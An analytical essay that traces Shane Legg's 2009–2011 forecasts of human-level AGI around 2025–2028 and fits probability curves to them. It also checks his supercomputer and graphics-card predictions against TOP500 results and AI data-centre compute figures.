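# Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI around 2028: what he predicted and how it has held up

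## What Legg predicted between 1999 and 2011

Shane Legg is a New Zealand machine-learning researcher who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief AGI scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which a 2023 TIME profile of Legg described as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. In December 2009 Legg wrote on his blog that human-level AGI, a machine of roughly human general intelligence, would most likely arrive around 2025, and he put its expected date at 2028. He kept both dates in 2010 and 2011, and in the 2020s he has restated the forecast as an even chance by 2028. Much of his forecast can now be checked, since 2025 is over and 2028 is little more than a year away. Checking it requires his exact wording, which later reports often get slightly wrong.

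Legg told TIME that he made the forecast before his doctorate, while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to the magazine, he took it seriously enough to go back to university. He started a PhD in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. The university's notice of his thesis defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is dated 17 June 2008. The thesis deals with AIXI, a theoretical model of an optimal AI that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, built by combining a theory of sequence prediction with decision theory. By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher in the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in November 2010. Legg therefore first published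 the forecast as a postdoc with no AI company to promote, and repeated it in 2010 and 2011 as a founder of one. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in April 2023, when Legg took his present title.

### Mode, median, mean and credibility region

A forecaster who is unsure of a date can spread probability over many years, and can then reasonably summarize the forecast as a single year in more than one way. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster considers seven outcomes equally likely: 2025, 2025, 2026, 2027, 2029, 2033 and 2038. The mode, or most likely date, is 2025, because it appears twice. The median, which has even odds before and after it, is 2027, the fourth of the seven. The mean, or expected value, is the probability-weighted average of all the dates, which is 2029. If the last outcome were 2052 instead of 2038, the mode and median would not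 change, but the mean would rise to 2031.

When Legg worked through his own beliefs in 2009, his most likely date for human-level AI stayed at about 2025, but he gave enough probability to the years between 2030 and 2040 to raise the average to 2028. He said he had become more systematic during the year, not more pessimistic.

A 90% credibility region is a range of dates to which the forecaster gives 90% probability. In 2010 Legg also said that his forecast followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The chance per year rises fairly steeply to a peak and then falls slowly. The median of a log-normal distribution lies between the mode and the mean, which for Legg were 2025 and 2028, so his even-odds date falls between those years.

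### The statements in order

The record of Legg's predictions up to 2011 consists of a recollection, an undated interview by Jonathan Despres (*Interview with Shane Legg*), three blog posts and a set of emailed answers. Legg first gave probabilities in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), his review of his predictions at the end of that year.

| Date | Where | What Legg gave | Condition he attached or accepted |
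|---|---|---|---|
| From 1999, as he later recalled | Posts of 2009 and 2010 | Roughly human-level AGI in 2025 | None stated |
| Undated, probably 2008 or 2009 | Interview with Despres | AI boom around 2020; human level passed in the mid-2020s | None stated |
| 7 December 2009 | Blog, "Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING" | Mode about 2025; expected value 2028; 90% region 2018 to 2036 | None stated |
| December 2010 | Blog, "Goodbye 2010" | Log-normal distribution; mode 2025; mean 2028 | None in the quoted passage |
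| 17 June 2011 | Emailed answers on the discussion site LessWrong | 10% by 2018; 50% by 2028; 90% by 2050 | No wars, no disasters, favourable politics and economics |
| 31 December 2011 | Blog | Unchanged: log-normal; mode 2025; mean 2028 | Nothing crazy, such as a nuclear war |

The starting date of 1999 rests on Legg's memory. In the 2009 post he wrote that 2025 had been his prediction for the last ten years, and in "Goodbye 2010" he dated it to 1999. But in October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he had formed the belief "around 2001", after reading Kurzweil. The two-year gap doesn't change the forecast, but it makes his claim to have held it for a decade before 2009 slightly less reliable.

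The interview with Despres gives that recollection some support, though the interview's date has to be inferred. Legg points readers to his thesis, so he was probably speaking after mid-2008, and he places the years before 2020 in "the next decade", so he was speaking before 2010. He also mentions an interest in cognitive bias in financial markets, which fits the finance postdoc he held in Lugano between his thesis and his time in London.

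Legg told Despres that AI stood where the internet had stood in 1988. He predicted that demand for machine-learning skills would become noticeable in the mainstream around the middle of the 2010s, and that a boom would come around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress, possibly after a market correction. AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". He also expected things to get "really crazy" some time from 2025 to 2040. That range covers the upheaval he expected to follow human-level AGI, not the arrival of AGI itself, so it isn't an early version of his credibility region.

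The date of the 2009 post is secure because a reader forwarded the whole text to a mailing list the same night. Legg based his forecast on the growth of computer power and what neuroscientists were learning about the brain, then gave the three figures in the table. He did not say how the 10% outside his region was divided between the years before 2018 and after 2036. An even split would give a 95% probability by 2036, but one reader at the time credited Legg with 95% by 2045. Another traced that figure to a graph of the forecast that David McFadzean had drawn and Legg had endorsed. The figure is compatible with the post only if more than half of the 10% lies after 2036.

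Carl Shulman objected to the region almost at once, in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He asked whether most people of similar ability and knowledge would give similar dates. If not, he argued, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could put 90% on a window of eighteen years. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computer power all at once, and that the few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that selection bias was quite likely, both in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all three subjects. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert in both AI and neuroscience who disagreed very strongly, above all with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that he doubted cognitive science would do much for AGI. Shulman's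 objection seems fair, because agreement among a handful of like-minded acquaintances is weak evidence for such a narrow region, and Legg did not give the explanation Shulman had asked for.

"Goodbye 2010" did not change the dates. Legg described the time until roughly human-level AGI as his longest-running prediction and said that the year before he had decided "to clarify things a bit" by giving an actual distribution. The new detail was that the distribution was log-normal. A full copy of the 2009 post survives, but none has been found for this post or the one of 31 December 2011. Their wording comes from passages that readers copied, so any qualification Legg made elsewhere in either post would be missing from the record.

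Legg gave his June 2011 answers by email to a LessWrong contributor who was asking AI researchers how seriously they took the technology's risks. The first question asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no wars, no disasters, and a political and economic course that favoured progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, without commentary. Because his probabilities depend on those assumptions, the dates are somewhat optimistic for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is possible.

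These figures do not quite match the blog. In 2009 Legg gave at least a 90% chance to human-level AI arriving by 2036, since his range from 2018 to 2036 alone held that much. In June 2011 he did not reach 90% until 2050. Legg did not make this comparison himself, but his figures put the 90% date at least fourteen years later than before. The even-odds date also moved later, because the blog's mean of 2028 on a log-normal curve puts that date before 2028, whereas in June 2011 he named 2028 itself.

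Six months later, on the last day of 2011, he wrote that he had decided "to once again leave my prediction" unchanged, and repeated the log-normal curve with its mean of 2028 and mode of 2025. He also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. The passage that readers preserved does not mention the June figures. Perhaps he had answered the email in round numbers without checking his curve, or perhaps the three-part question led him to express a doubt about the far future that a mean and a mode do not capture. Both 2011 forecasts include the number 2028, but the blog version is bolder.

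### Three common misreadings

Most accounts from the 2020s confuse two versions of Legg's forecast, a mean date of 2028 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. A press report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted says Legg announced a 50–50 chance by 2028 on his blog at the very end of 2011. The post from that day gives a mean of 2028 but no such odds, which come from his LessWrong answers in June. The 2023 podcast probably added to the confusion, because Patel read out the December 2011 sentence, including the mean and mode, and Legg went on to say that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI, that will count only slightly against a forecast of even odds. It will count more against a forecast with a mean of 2028 and a long right tail, because such a forecast puts more than half of the probability on earlier years.

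The second mistake is to date the forecast to 2011. It was already public in December 2009, when the blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported it as "2025 to 2028", with a range of 2018 to 2036, and put 2025 in the headline. TIME correctly ties the 50% figure to the 2011 LessWrong interview and reports Legg's claim that the prediction went back much further, but a reader could easily conclude that nothing was on paper before 2011. Headlines of the 2020s use 2028, the later and safer of Legg's two dates, so a reader who sees only the recent coverage may never learn that 2025, the year he thought most likely, has already passed.

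A third error is to treat the early end of Legg's forecast as the forecast itself. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry in an online tracker of AI predictions, lists 2018 as his "predicted arrival", counts seven years from 2011, and marks the prediction closed and incorrect. The entry includes a sentence in quotation marks about a modal estimate around 2025 and significant weight on the years around 2018, but no such sentence appears in the LessWrong answers it cites. In those answers, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, and that year was the lower end of the 90% region in his 2009 post. He therefore expected 2018 to pass without AGI, and the fact that it did counts very slightly in his favour.

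### What he left undefined

Legg never precisely defined what all these figures were forecasting. In the 2009 post he wrote only of "roughly human level AGI". When the LessWrong questioner asked how fast a human-level AGI might improve itself, Legg objected that "human level" is "a rather vague term", because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and it would matter a great deal which. That objection applies equally to his own forecast.

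Legg had a definition of intelligence. He told Despres that a superintelligent machine would be one "that can achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments", and his thesis gives a formal, mathematical version of the idea. But his forecast did not specify how wide the range had to be, or how good the performance, before a machine counted as level with a person. Elsewhere in the June answers he said there was no agreement on what intelligence is or how to measure it. He came closest to offering a test when the questioner asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn to play a really wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. He thought "we'll be getting close" at that point, so the milestone would 
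indicate that human-level AI was near, not that it had arrived. He gave Patel a working definition in 2023, almost fourteen years after the first published figures.

The vagueness is a bigger problem because Legg also predicted, in the 2009 post and in the interview with Despres, that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived when it did. He may well have been right about how people would behave. But without a threshold fixed in advance, a dispute in 2025 over whether AGI exists is consistent both with stubborn sceptics denying that it has arrived and with enthusiasts declaring it too early.

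## Turning his figures into a probability curve

Legg left his target vague, but his dates are precise enough that fitting a curve to them gives a probability for any year. He published only a mode, a mean and a 90% region on his blog, and three dates on LessWrong. He never published the parameters of his curve. The calculations below start from his dates but are not his own.

The log-normal shape comes from Legg, although he named it only in 2010. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* doesn't name a distribution, but it says the 90% region of his belief distribution "comes out at" 2018 to 2036, which suggests he was working from some curve when he wrote it.

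### From two dates to a curve

A log-normal distribution suits a waiting time, here counted from the day of the forecast, because it rules out negative values. Two numbers fix its shape: the centre μ and the spread σ of the bell curve for the logarithm. Three formulas link these two numbers to the dates a forecaster is likely to quote:

- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

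Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If σ is close to zero, the three dates almost coincide. As σ grows, the mode moves earlier and the mean moves later, so the gap between a forecaster's mode and mean shows how wide the curve is.

*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* dates from 7 December 2009, so the end of that year is a convenient starting point. If 2025 and 2028 stand for the first day of each year, the mode lies 15 years ahead and the mean 18. Dividing the formula for the mean by the formula for the mode removes μ and leaves one equation for σ:

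- 18/15 = exp(1.5σ²)
- σ² = ln(1.2)/1.5 = 0.1215, so σ = 0.349
- μ = ln(15) + 0.1215 = 2.830
- median = exp(2.830) = 16.9 years

Legg's blog figures imply even odds of human-level AI 16.9 years after the end of 2009, in December 2026. That is a little over a year before 2028, the year most people now associate with him.

To find the chance of arrival within t years, take the logarithm of t, subtract μ, divide by σ, and look up the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the result. For the end of 2028, t is 19 and its logarithm is 2.944. Subtracting 2.830 and dividing by 0.349 gives 0.33, and 63% of a bell curve lies below that point. So the blog forecast gave human-level AGI a 63% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, as seen from 2009. (The figure changes as years go by without AGI, which is a separate matter.)

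The fitted σ of 0.349 implies roughly a two-in-three chance that the true waiting time is within a factor of exp(0.349), or about 1.4, of the median. This corresponds to human-level AI arriving between the end of 2021 and the end of 2033, a fairly narrow range for an invention that nobody knew how to make.

Calling the mode the "most likely date" makes it sound more probable than it is. On the fitted curve, 2025 had about a 7% chance of being the year human-level AGI arrived. No other year had a noticeably higher chance, and 2024's was almost the same. The curve gave a 36% chance of arrival before 2025 began and 44% by the time it ended. Someone who held exactly Legg's view in 2009 would therefore have thought it slightly more likely than not that 2025 would end without human-level AGI.

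### Testing the curve against the 90% region

A log-normal curve with a fixed starting date has only two adjustable numbers, and the mode and mean determine both. The 90% region was not used in the fit, so it can serve as a test of the curve.

The usual way to build a 90% region is to cut 5% from each end of the curve. On the fitted curve, this gives a region from mid-2019 to the start of 2040. Legg's region runs from 2018 to 2036, so the fitted one starts more than a year later and ends about four years later.

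Another common convention defines a 90% region as the shortest span that holds 90% of the probability, even if the amounts left on either side are unequal. On the fitted curve, that span runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, close to what Legg wrote. His region, read literally as running from the start of 2018 to the end of 2036, holds 89% of the probability on the fitted curve.

The two conventions give different ranges because the curve is lopsided. The range with equal probability cut from each end runs from mid-2019, where the curve gives about a 3% chance per year, to the start of 2040, where it gives only about 1%. Replacing some of the low-probability years at the far end with fewer, higher-probability years at the near end shortens the range while keeping the total probability the same. The range is shortest when the curve is equally high at both ends, at a little under 2% a year. For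 a log-normal curve, those ends lie at equal ratios from the mode, which here puts them at 15 years divided by 1.84 and 15 years multiplied by 1.84.

If Legg's region left out 5% on each side, the log-normal curve with those cuts would have its mode near the end of 2022 and its mean in 2025, both more than two years earlier than the dates he gave. If the region is instead the shortest span, all four of his numbers describe nearly the same curve. The shortest-span reading is therefore a good inference, but Legg never said which convention he used.

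The fitted curve also suggests how he divided the remaining 10%, which he didn't specify in his post. It puts a little under 2% before 2018 and about 9% after 2036, so his doubt seems to have been mainly that AGI would take longer. The two figures add up to slightly more than 10% because the curve puts slightly less than 90% between those years.

The central result depends little on the log-normal shape. A gamma distribution, another standard curve for waiting times, with the same mode and mean gives 61% by the end of 2028 instead of 63%. But its shortest 90% span runs from about 2016 to 2039, noticeably wider than Legg's. His 2009 region therefore fits the log-normal distribution he described a year later, and fits the gamma distribution less well.

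Legg attributed his later mean to the weight he gave to the 2030s. The curve is also consistent with that explanation, since it puts about 27% of the total probability in that decade.

### The LessWrong answers give a wider curve

Legg's June 2011 answers need less interpretation, because he stated the probabilities himself: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Measured from mid-2011 to the start of each year, the waiting times are 6.5, 16.5 and 38.5 years, with 16.5 as the median. On a log-normal curve, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the 90% and 10% waiting times equals 2.563 times σ. The ratio is 38.5/6.5, or 5.9, and its logarithm is 1.78, so σ is 0.69.

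Two dates are enough to define a log-normal curve, so the third again provides a small check. If Legg's answers were exactly log-normal, the median would be √(6.5 × 38.5), or 15.8 years. His median of 16.5 is close enough, given that he answered in whole years. The answers have the same general shape as the blog forecast, but σ has doubled, so the curve is wider.

With σ at 0.69, the mode falls in late 2021 and the mean in mid-2032, whereas Legg's blog gave a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. There is a two-in-three chance that the wait falls within a factor of 2 of its median, up from a factor of 1.4. The shortest span containing 90% of the probability runs 38 years, from 2014 to 2052, about twice the length of the region he had published eighteen months earlier.

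| | Curve fitted to the blog figures | Legg's LessWrong answers, or the curve fitted to them |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2025 (stated) | Late 2021 (fitted) |
| 10% date | Late 2020 (fitted) | 2018 (stated) |
| 50% date | End of 2026 (fitted) | 2028 (stated) |
| Mean | 2028 (stated) | Mid-2032 (fitted) |
| 90% date | Mid-2036 (fitted) | 2050 (stated) |
| Shortest 90% span | 2018 to 2037 (fitted) | 2014 to 2052 (fitted) |

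If Legg had read his answers off the blog curve, they would have been about 2021, 2027 and 2036. Rounding could explain the difference in the middle year, and perhaps in the first, but not the difference between 2036 and the 2050 he gave.

The questioner's favourable assumptions cannot explain either why the June forecast has a much longer late tail than the 2009 post, which attached no such conditions. The assumptions remove several of the ways in which AGI might come late, so they should bring the 90% date forward. Without them, the June forecast would presumably stretch even further beyond 2050.

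Legg's "unchanged" in December 2011 is hard to take at face value, because six months earlier he had given probabilities that no log-normal curve with the blog's mode and mean can match. The wider June figures are closer to what Carl Shulman wanted when he objected to the narrow region, but there is no evidence that Legg had the objection in mind. If he did, he went back to the narrow curve by the end of the year.

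### McFadzean's graph and the late tail

A graph of the prediction by David McFadzean was once a third source for the shape of the forecast. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* links to it in its last sentence. The forwarded copy lacks that sentence, so Legg apparently added it after the post had gone out. The link later broke, and a commenter, Tim Tyler, wrote under the post that he had saved the graph and uploaded it to his own page on machine intelligence.

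LessWrong readers associated the graph with a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2045. The curve fitted to Legg's mode and mean reaches 95% at the start of 2040 and 98% by the start of 2045. The difference is therefore five years in date, or three percentage points in probability. A reader could easily misjudge the far end of a curve by three points when reading it by eye.

Taken at face value, though, the figure implies a slightly wider curve than the blog post does. A log-normal with its mode at 2025 and 95% of its probability by 2045 has a σ of about 0.41 and a mean in 2029, about a year later than Legg's. This curve is still much closer to the blog post's than to those implied by the LessWrong answers.

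The late dates that people quote for Legg (2036, 2045 and 2050) can't be read as a steady drift, because 2036 is the upper end of a 90% region, 2045 is a 95% date and 2050 is a 90% date. The comparable 95% dates are about 2040 for the blog figures, 2045 for the graph and 2063 for the curve fitted to the LessWrong answers. The corresponding medians are the end of 2026, late 2027 and the start of 2028. From the narrowest version to the widest, the median moves by about thirteen months and the 95% date by 23 years.

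The tail moves so easily partly because the blog's mode and mean fix it only loosely. Legg said his mode was "about 2025". If it was 2024, σ rises to 0.41 and the 95% date moves to the middle of 2042. A mode of 2026 lowers σ to 0.28 and brings the 95% date forward to 2037. The chance by the end of 2028 stays at 63% in both cases. Legg's 90% region keeps σ near 0.35, because the shortest spans containing 90% of the probability for the other two values don't begin and end in the years he gave.

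Legg and Tyler both put the peak around 2025, but that doesn't mean their forecasts agree. Tyler, in *How long before superintelligence?*, drew a roughly bell-shaped curve and told Legg that they seemed to agree to the year. Tyler's curve, however, is for machines vastly smarter than people in most domains, which he expected to come soon after human-level ones. He also described its spread only as fairly substantial, so we can't tell whether its tail matches Legg's.

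### The choices a marker has to make

Scoring the forecast requires settling some details that Legg left open, including the starting date. A log-normal curve needs a zero point, and a careless choice can ruin the fit. If the curve started at the year 0, the same mode and mean would imply an uncertainty of more than sixty years either way. Sensible starting dates give similar results. Starting from the end of 2011, when Legg last repeated the figures, gives a 64% probability by the end of 2028. Starting from the end of 1999, when by his own account he already held the prediction, gives 60%. The median stays in December 2026 in both cases. The 1999 start fits the region less well, since its shortest 90% span runs from the middle of 2015 to the end of 2039. The end of 2009, when he first published the numbers, is the better choice.

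"By 2028" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last. The blog curve gives 57% for the first day and 63% for the last, because the probability rises quickly near the centre of the curve. The same ambiguity affects the inputs, Legg's 2025 and 2028. If he meant the middle of those years, the whole curve shifts later by about half a year and the chance by the end of 2028 drops to 60%.

The choice between the blog and LessWrong makes the largest difference. Anyone scoring the blog forecast who relied on IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* (2023), which also attributes the even odds to the blog, would use a probability of 50% instead of 63%.

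| Curve and reading | Chance by the start of 2028 | Chance by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Blog, counted from the end of 2009 | 57% | 63% |
| Blog, counted from the end of 2011 | 57% | 64% |
| Blog, counted from the end of 1999 | 55% | 60% |
| Blog, his years read as mid-year | 54% | 60% |
| LessWrong, "by 2028" read as the start of the year | 50% | 53% |
| LessWrong, "by 2028" read as the end of the year | 46% | 50% |

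All the percentages in the table are calculations from Legg's dates, except the two entries of 50%, which restate his answer.

The Brier score, which can be used to compare these forecasts, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower is better. If human-level AGI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the blog curve's 63% scores 0.40 and the LessWrong answer's 50% scores 0.25. If it has arrived, they score 0.14 and 0.25. Even odds score the same whatever happens, so the outcome at the end of 2028 is little help in judging the LessWrong answer. The outcome does change the blog curve's score, although a miss would hardly refute the curve, because it left a 37% chance of one.

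The two curves differ much more in the 2030s than in 2025. The chance of AGI by the end of 2025 was 44% on the blog curve and 43% on the LessWrong one. The chance that AGI still has not arrived by the end of 2036 is about 9% on the blog curve and 27% on the LessWrong one.

The blog curve is the better one to treat as Legg's forecast on record up to 2011, because he chose its form himself and published its mode and mean three times, the last time after he gave the LessWrong answers. Those answers are better evidence of how unsure he was about the later years, because in them he gave a 90% date directly. A fair assessment would use the blog curve for dates near the centre, where the two sources nearly agree, and report both for dates after about 2030.

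## Checking the argument from computer power

Legg's argument from computer power is easier to check than his argument from the brain, because he gave it numbers and deadlines. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* it has four steps:

1. The speed of the fastest computers had grown exponentially for 50 years.
2. The growth would roughly continue, to about 10^18 calculations per second (FLOPS) by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if it slowed a bit after 2020.
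3. Computer power was therefore unlikely to be what stood in the way of AGI. The main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.
4. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could use them to search for algorithms and could get away with less efficient ones.

The 50 years of growth came from a graph of estimated LINPACK scores. LINPACK is a test in which a computer solves a very large set of linear equations, and the TOP500 list uses it to rank the world's supercomputers twice a year. For the years after 2010, Legg plotted two machines already under construction. He also plotted a first exaFLOPS machine (10^18 FLOPS) at 2019, in grey because it was more speculative. IBM was then discussing how to build one.

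### An exaFLOPS by 2020

The first exaFLOPS supercomputer arrived a little late. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, posted the first LINPACK score above 10^18 FLOPS on the TOP500 list of 30 May 2022. That was 17 months late if "by 2020" means by the end of the year, and 29 months late if it means by the start.

The fastest machine in November 2020 was Japan's Fugaku, at 442 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, a thousandth of an exaFLOPS). Legg's starting point was Jaguar, also at Oak Ridge, which led the November 2009 list at 1.76 petaFLOPS. The growth rates below are calculated from the top scores on the list.

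| Period | Top LINPACK score | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 1993 (first list) to November 2009 | 59.7 gigaFLOPS to 1.76 petaFLOPS | 87% |
| November 2009 to November 2020, needed | 1.76 petaFLOPS to 1 exaFLOPS | 78% |
| November 2009 to November 2020, actual | 1.76 to 442 petaFLOPS | 65% |
| November 2020 to November 2026, actual | 442 petaFLOPS to 2.198 exaFLOPS | 31% |
| November 2026 to November 2029, needed | 2.198 to 100 exaFLOPS | 257% |

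Legg needed slightly slower growth than the list had shown since 1993, so he wasn't extrapolating wildly. The shortfall of 13 percentage points a year compounded to a factor of 2.3 over eleven years.

The slowdown had probably begun before he wrote. *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, in The Next Platform, dates the start of the list's slowdown to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, which had let engineers make chips faster without overheating them. One year of slower growth would have been hard to spot on a 50-year graph. By Legg's deadline the slowdown was obvious, and TOP500 (2020) described a flattening growth curve and the fewest new entries since the list began.

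People who made the same forecast much later were off by about as much as Legg, who was forecasting a decade ahead. Greg (2017) put the question *When will the first exaflop performer appear?* to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The 81 people who answered before it closed at the end of 2018 collectively expected August 2020, 21 months too early. Legg had also given a less exact date in a London talk on Halloween 2009, five weeks before the post. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported that Legg expected AI researchers to have exaFLOPS supercomputers by the early 2020s, and that forecast came true.

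### 10^20 before 2030

Supercomputers will almost certainly miss Legg's second number, 10^20 FLOPS by the end of 2029, if measured on LINPACK. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, still leads the list of 16 November 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOPS, and the top ten hasn't changed since June (TOP500, 2026). To reach 10^20 by the last list before the deadline, the top score would have to grow by a factor of 3.6 every year for three years. At the 31% annual growth seen since 2020, it would get there in 2041. Even at the pace of the 2010s, it would take until 2034.

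Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) puts the combined total for all 500 machines on the list at 19.57 exaFLOPS, about a fifth of what Legg expected from a single computer. He had allowed for only a mild slowdown after 2020, since going from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPS in ten years still takes growth of 58% a year.

Even optimistic forecasts for supercomputers don't support the prediction. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first zettaFLOPS machine (10^21 FLOPS) in April 2034. If that means a LINPACK score, the record would have to more than double every year from now until then. With steady growth, it would pass 10^20 FLOPS in mid-2031.

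AI data centers give the opposite result. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, peaks at about 10^15 FLOPS in the 16-bit arithmetic common in neural networks. A cluster of 200,000 H100s peaks at about 2×10^20 FLOPS, twice Legg's figure. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, for the two biggest of the 96 sites it follows, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. Together they have the equivalent of 2,120,369 H100s, or about 2×10^21 FLOPS. The larger site must have at least half of that, which is about ten times Legg's figure.

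Most of the difference comes from precision. LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can ruin a scientific simulation. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and a chip can process far more numbers per second when each has fewer bits. An H100 peaks at about 6.7×10^13 FLOPS on 64-bit numbers, so the same 200,000 chips would reach at most 1.3×10^19 FLOPS, or 13% of Legg's figure.

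Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, has a wide gap between its LINPACK score and its peak speed at low precision. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives its LINPACK score as 220.79 petaFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its peak as 20 exaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 40 exaFLOPS with 4-bit numbers, the latter 180 times the LINPACK score. LineShine gains much less from low precision because it has no chips specialised for it. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it reached 7.92 exaFLOPS on a mixed-precision version of the test, which placed it fourth but was only 3.6 times its ordinary score.

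LINPACK scores also measure a whole machine working on one problem, whereas the cluster figures multiply a chip's rated peak by the number of chips. Real training runs usually achieve less than half of that total.

Legg's graph showed LINPACK scores, so a strict assessment has to use LINPACK. By that measure, his forecast for 2020 was slightly too high, and his forecast for 2030 will very probably be far too high. Both would be correct if judged by low-precision speed, since Fugaku passed an exaFLOPS on a mixed-precision test in June 2020. This looser measure is defensible because Legg cared about hardware for AI, and in the same post he quoted a 32-bit speed for desktop computers, not a 64-bit one. The TOP500 has also stopped covering the largest computers. Tom's Hardware reports that the November list has only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and attributes this to AI data centers taking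 the hardware.

But choosing the measure after seeing the results makes it too easy to judge a forecast correct. The fairest assessment is probably that Legg's LINPACK numbers were too high, while years before his deadline AI developers had the enormous computing power his argument depended on.

### Faster PCs and the graphics-card market

Legg also made predictions about ordinary computers, and most of these did worse. In *The Teenies*, a list of predictions for the 2010s from around New Year 2010, he expected computers to become about 50 times faster over the decade. He was "a bit nervous" about this prediction, and he didn't specify the type of computer or how speed should be measured.

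According to his December post, a PC with two high-end graphics cards could then reach about 10^13 FLOPS when multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers. In September 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3090, its fastest card for gamers, with a rated 32-bit speed of 3.6×10^13 FLOPS. A PC with two of them would be about seven times faster than the one Legg described. The top supercomputer became 251 times faster over roughly the same period, so a factor of 50 was much too high for a gaming PC and much too low for a supercomputer.

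According to Wood, Legg assumed in the Halloween talk that petaFLOPS desktops would be widely available by the early 2020s, which Wood considered a fairly modest extrapolation. This required a hundredfold increase on the two-card PC. The prediction failed on the measure Legg used for desktops. Nvidia's best gaming card of late 2022, the RTX 4090, had a rated 32-bit speed of 8.3×10^13 FLOPS, a twelfth of a petaFLOPS. By Nvidia's specifications, the card exceeds a petaFLOPS only in 8-bit arithmetic, and only when it can skip calculations involving zeros.

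His worst hardware prediction was that the graphics-card market would collapse during the 2010s. He thought the cards would soon be better than most consumers cared to pay for, and that ordinary processors might take over their work. He compared this to music, arguing that most people can hear that an MP3 file is worse than an uncompressed recording, but the difference is too small for them to care.

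Readers objected immediately, and a commenter called Roko proposed a bet that high-end gaming PCs would still have separate graphics chips in 2020, with top models of the chips costing at least $200. Legg replied that this wasn't quite his prediction, because the market could collapse even if such PCs still contained the cards.

On 15 January 2010 he softened the claim. He now estimated that three-dimensional displays might double the demand for graphics power, higher resolution might multiply it by 5, and better image quality might multiply it by another 10. This combined increase of about a hundredfold might sustain the market until the end of the decade. He thought that a collapse, if it came, would more likely be caused by a company such as Intel building cutting-edge graphics into its main processors.

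The market did not collapse, and graphics chips became the main hardware for AI. The H100 descends from them. Frontier, which finally reached Legg's exaFLOPS, uses AMD graphics processors. Of the five exaFLOPS machines on the current list, only LineShine has no accelerators, the chips that take over heavy parallel calculation from the main processors. Tom's Hardware counts accelerators in 291 of the list's 500 systems.

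The miss matters because Legg's revised estimate counted only demand for better pictures and ignored demand from his own field. He had good reason to consider it, since his December post mentioned a paper in which graphics cards made training deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, roughly a hundred times faster. Replying to a reader under the same post, he explained why such chips are efficient. Energy use rises with the square of a processor's frequency, so 100 cores running at a tenth of the speed can do ten times the work for the same energy, if the problem splits into many small parts. He added that this was a move towards how the brain computes, using very many slow neurons.

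Legg therefore understood why graphics chips suited neural networks but didn't foresee that neural networks would become a huge market for the chips. His forecast for AI depended on that market more than he seems to have noticed. As the commenter Kevembuangga pointed out under *The Teenies*, gamers were paying for progress in chips. If their spending had collapsed before AI companies could replace it, cheap parallel hardware would have improved more slowly, and AI research probably would have too. Legg expected that collapse, at least for a couple of weeks, but didn't change his date for AGI.

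### Machine speed and training compute

Legg's hardware figures are all speeds, but the progress of the past decade owes more to training compute, the total number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is speed multiplied by time, so a company can raise it by buying faster chips, buying more chips, or running them for longer.

Training one large language model shows how the two quantities relate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the final training run of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. If each chip achieved 40% of its 10^15 FLOPS peak, the run took about 4.4×10^25 FLOP. If we ignore differences in numerical precision, Jaguar would have needed about 800 years to do the same computation at its LINPACK speed. A machine of 10^18 FLOPS would need 17 months, and one of 10^20 FLOPS about five days.

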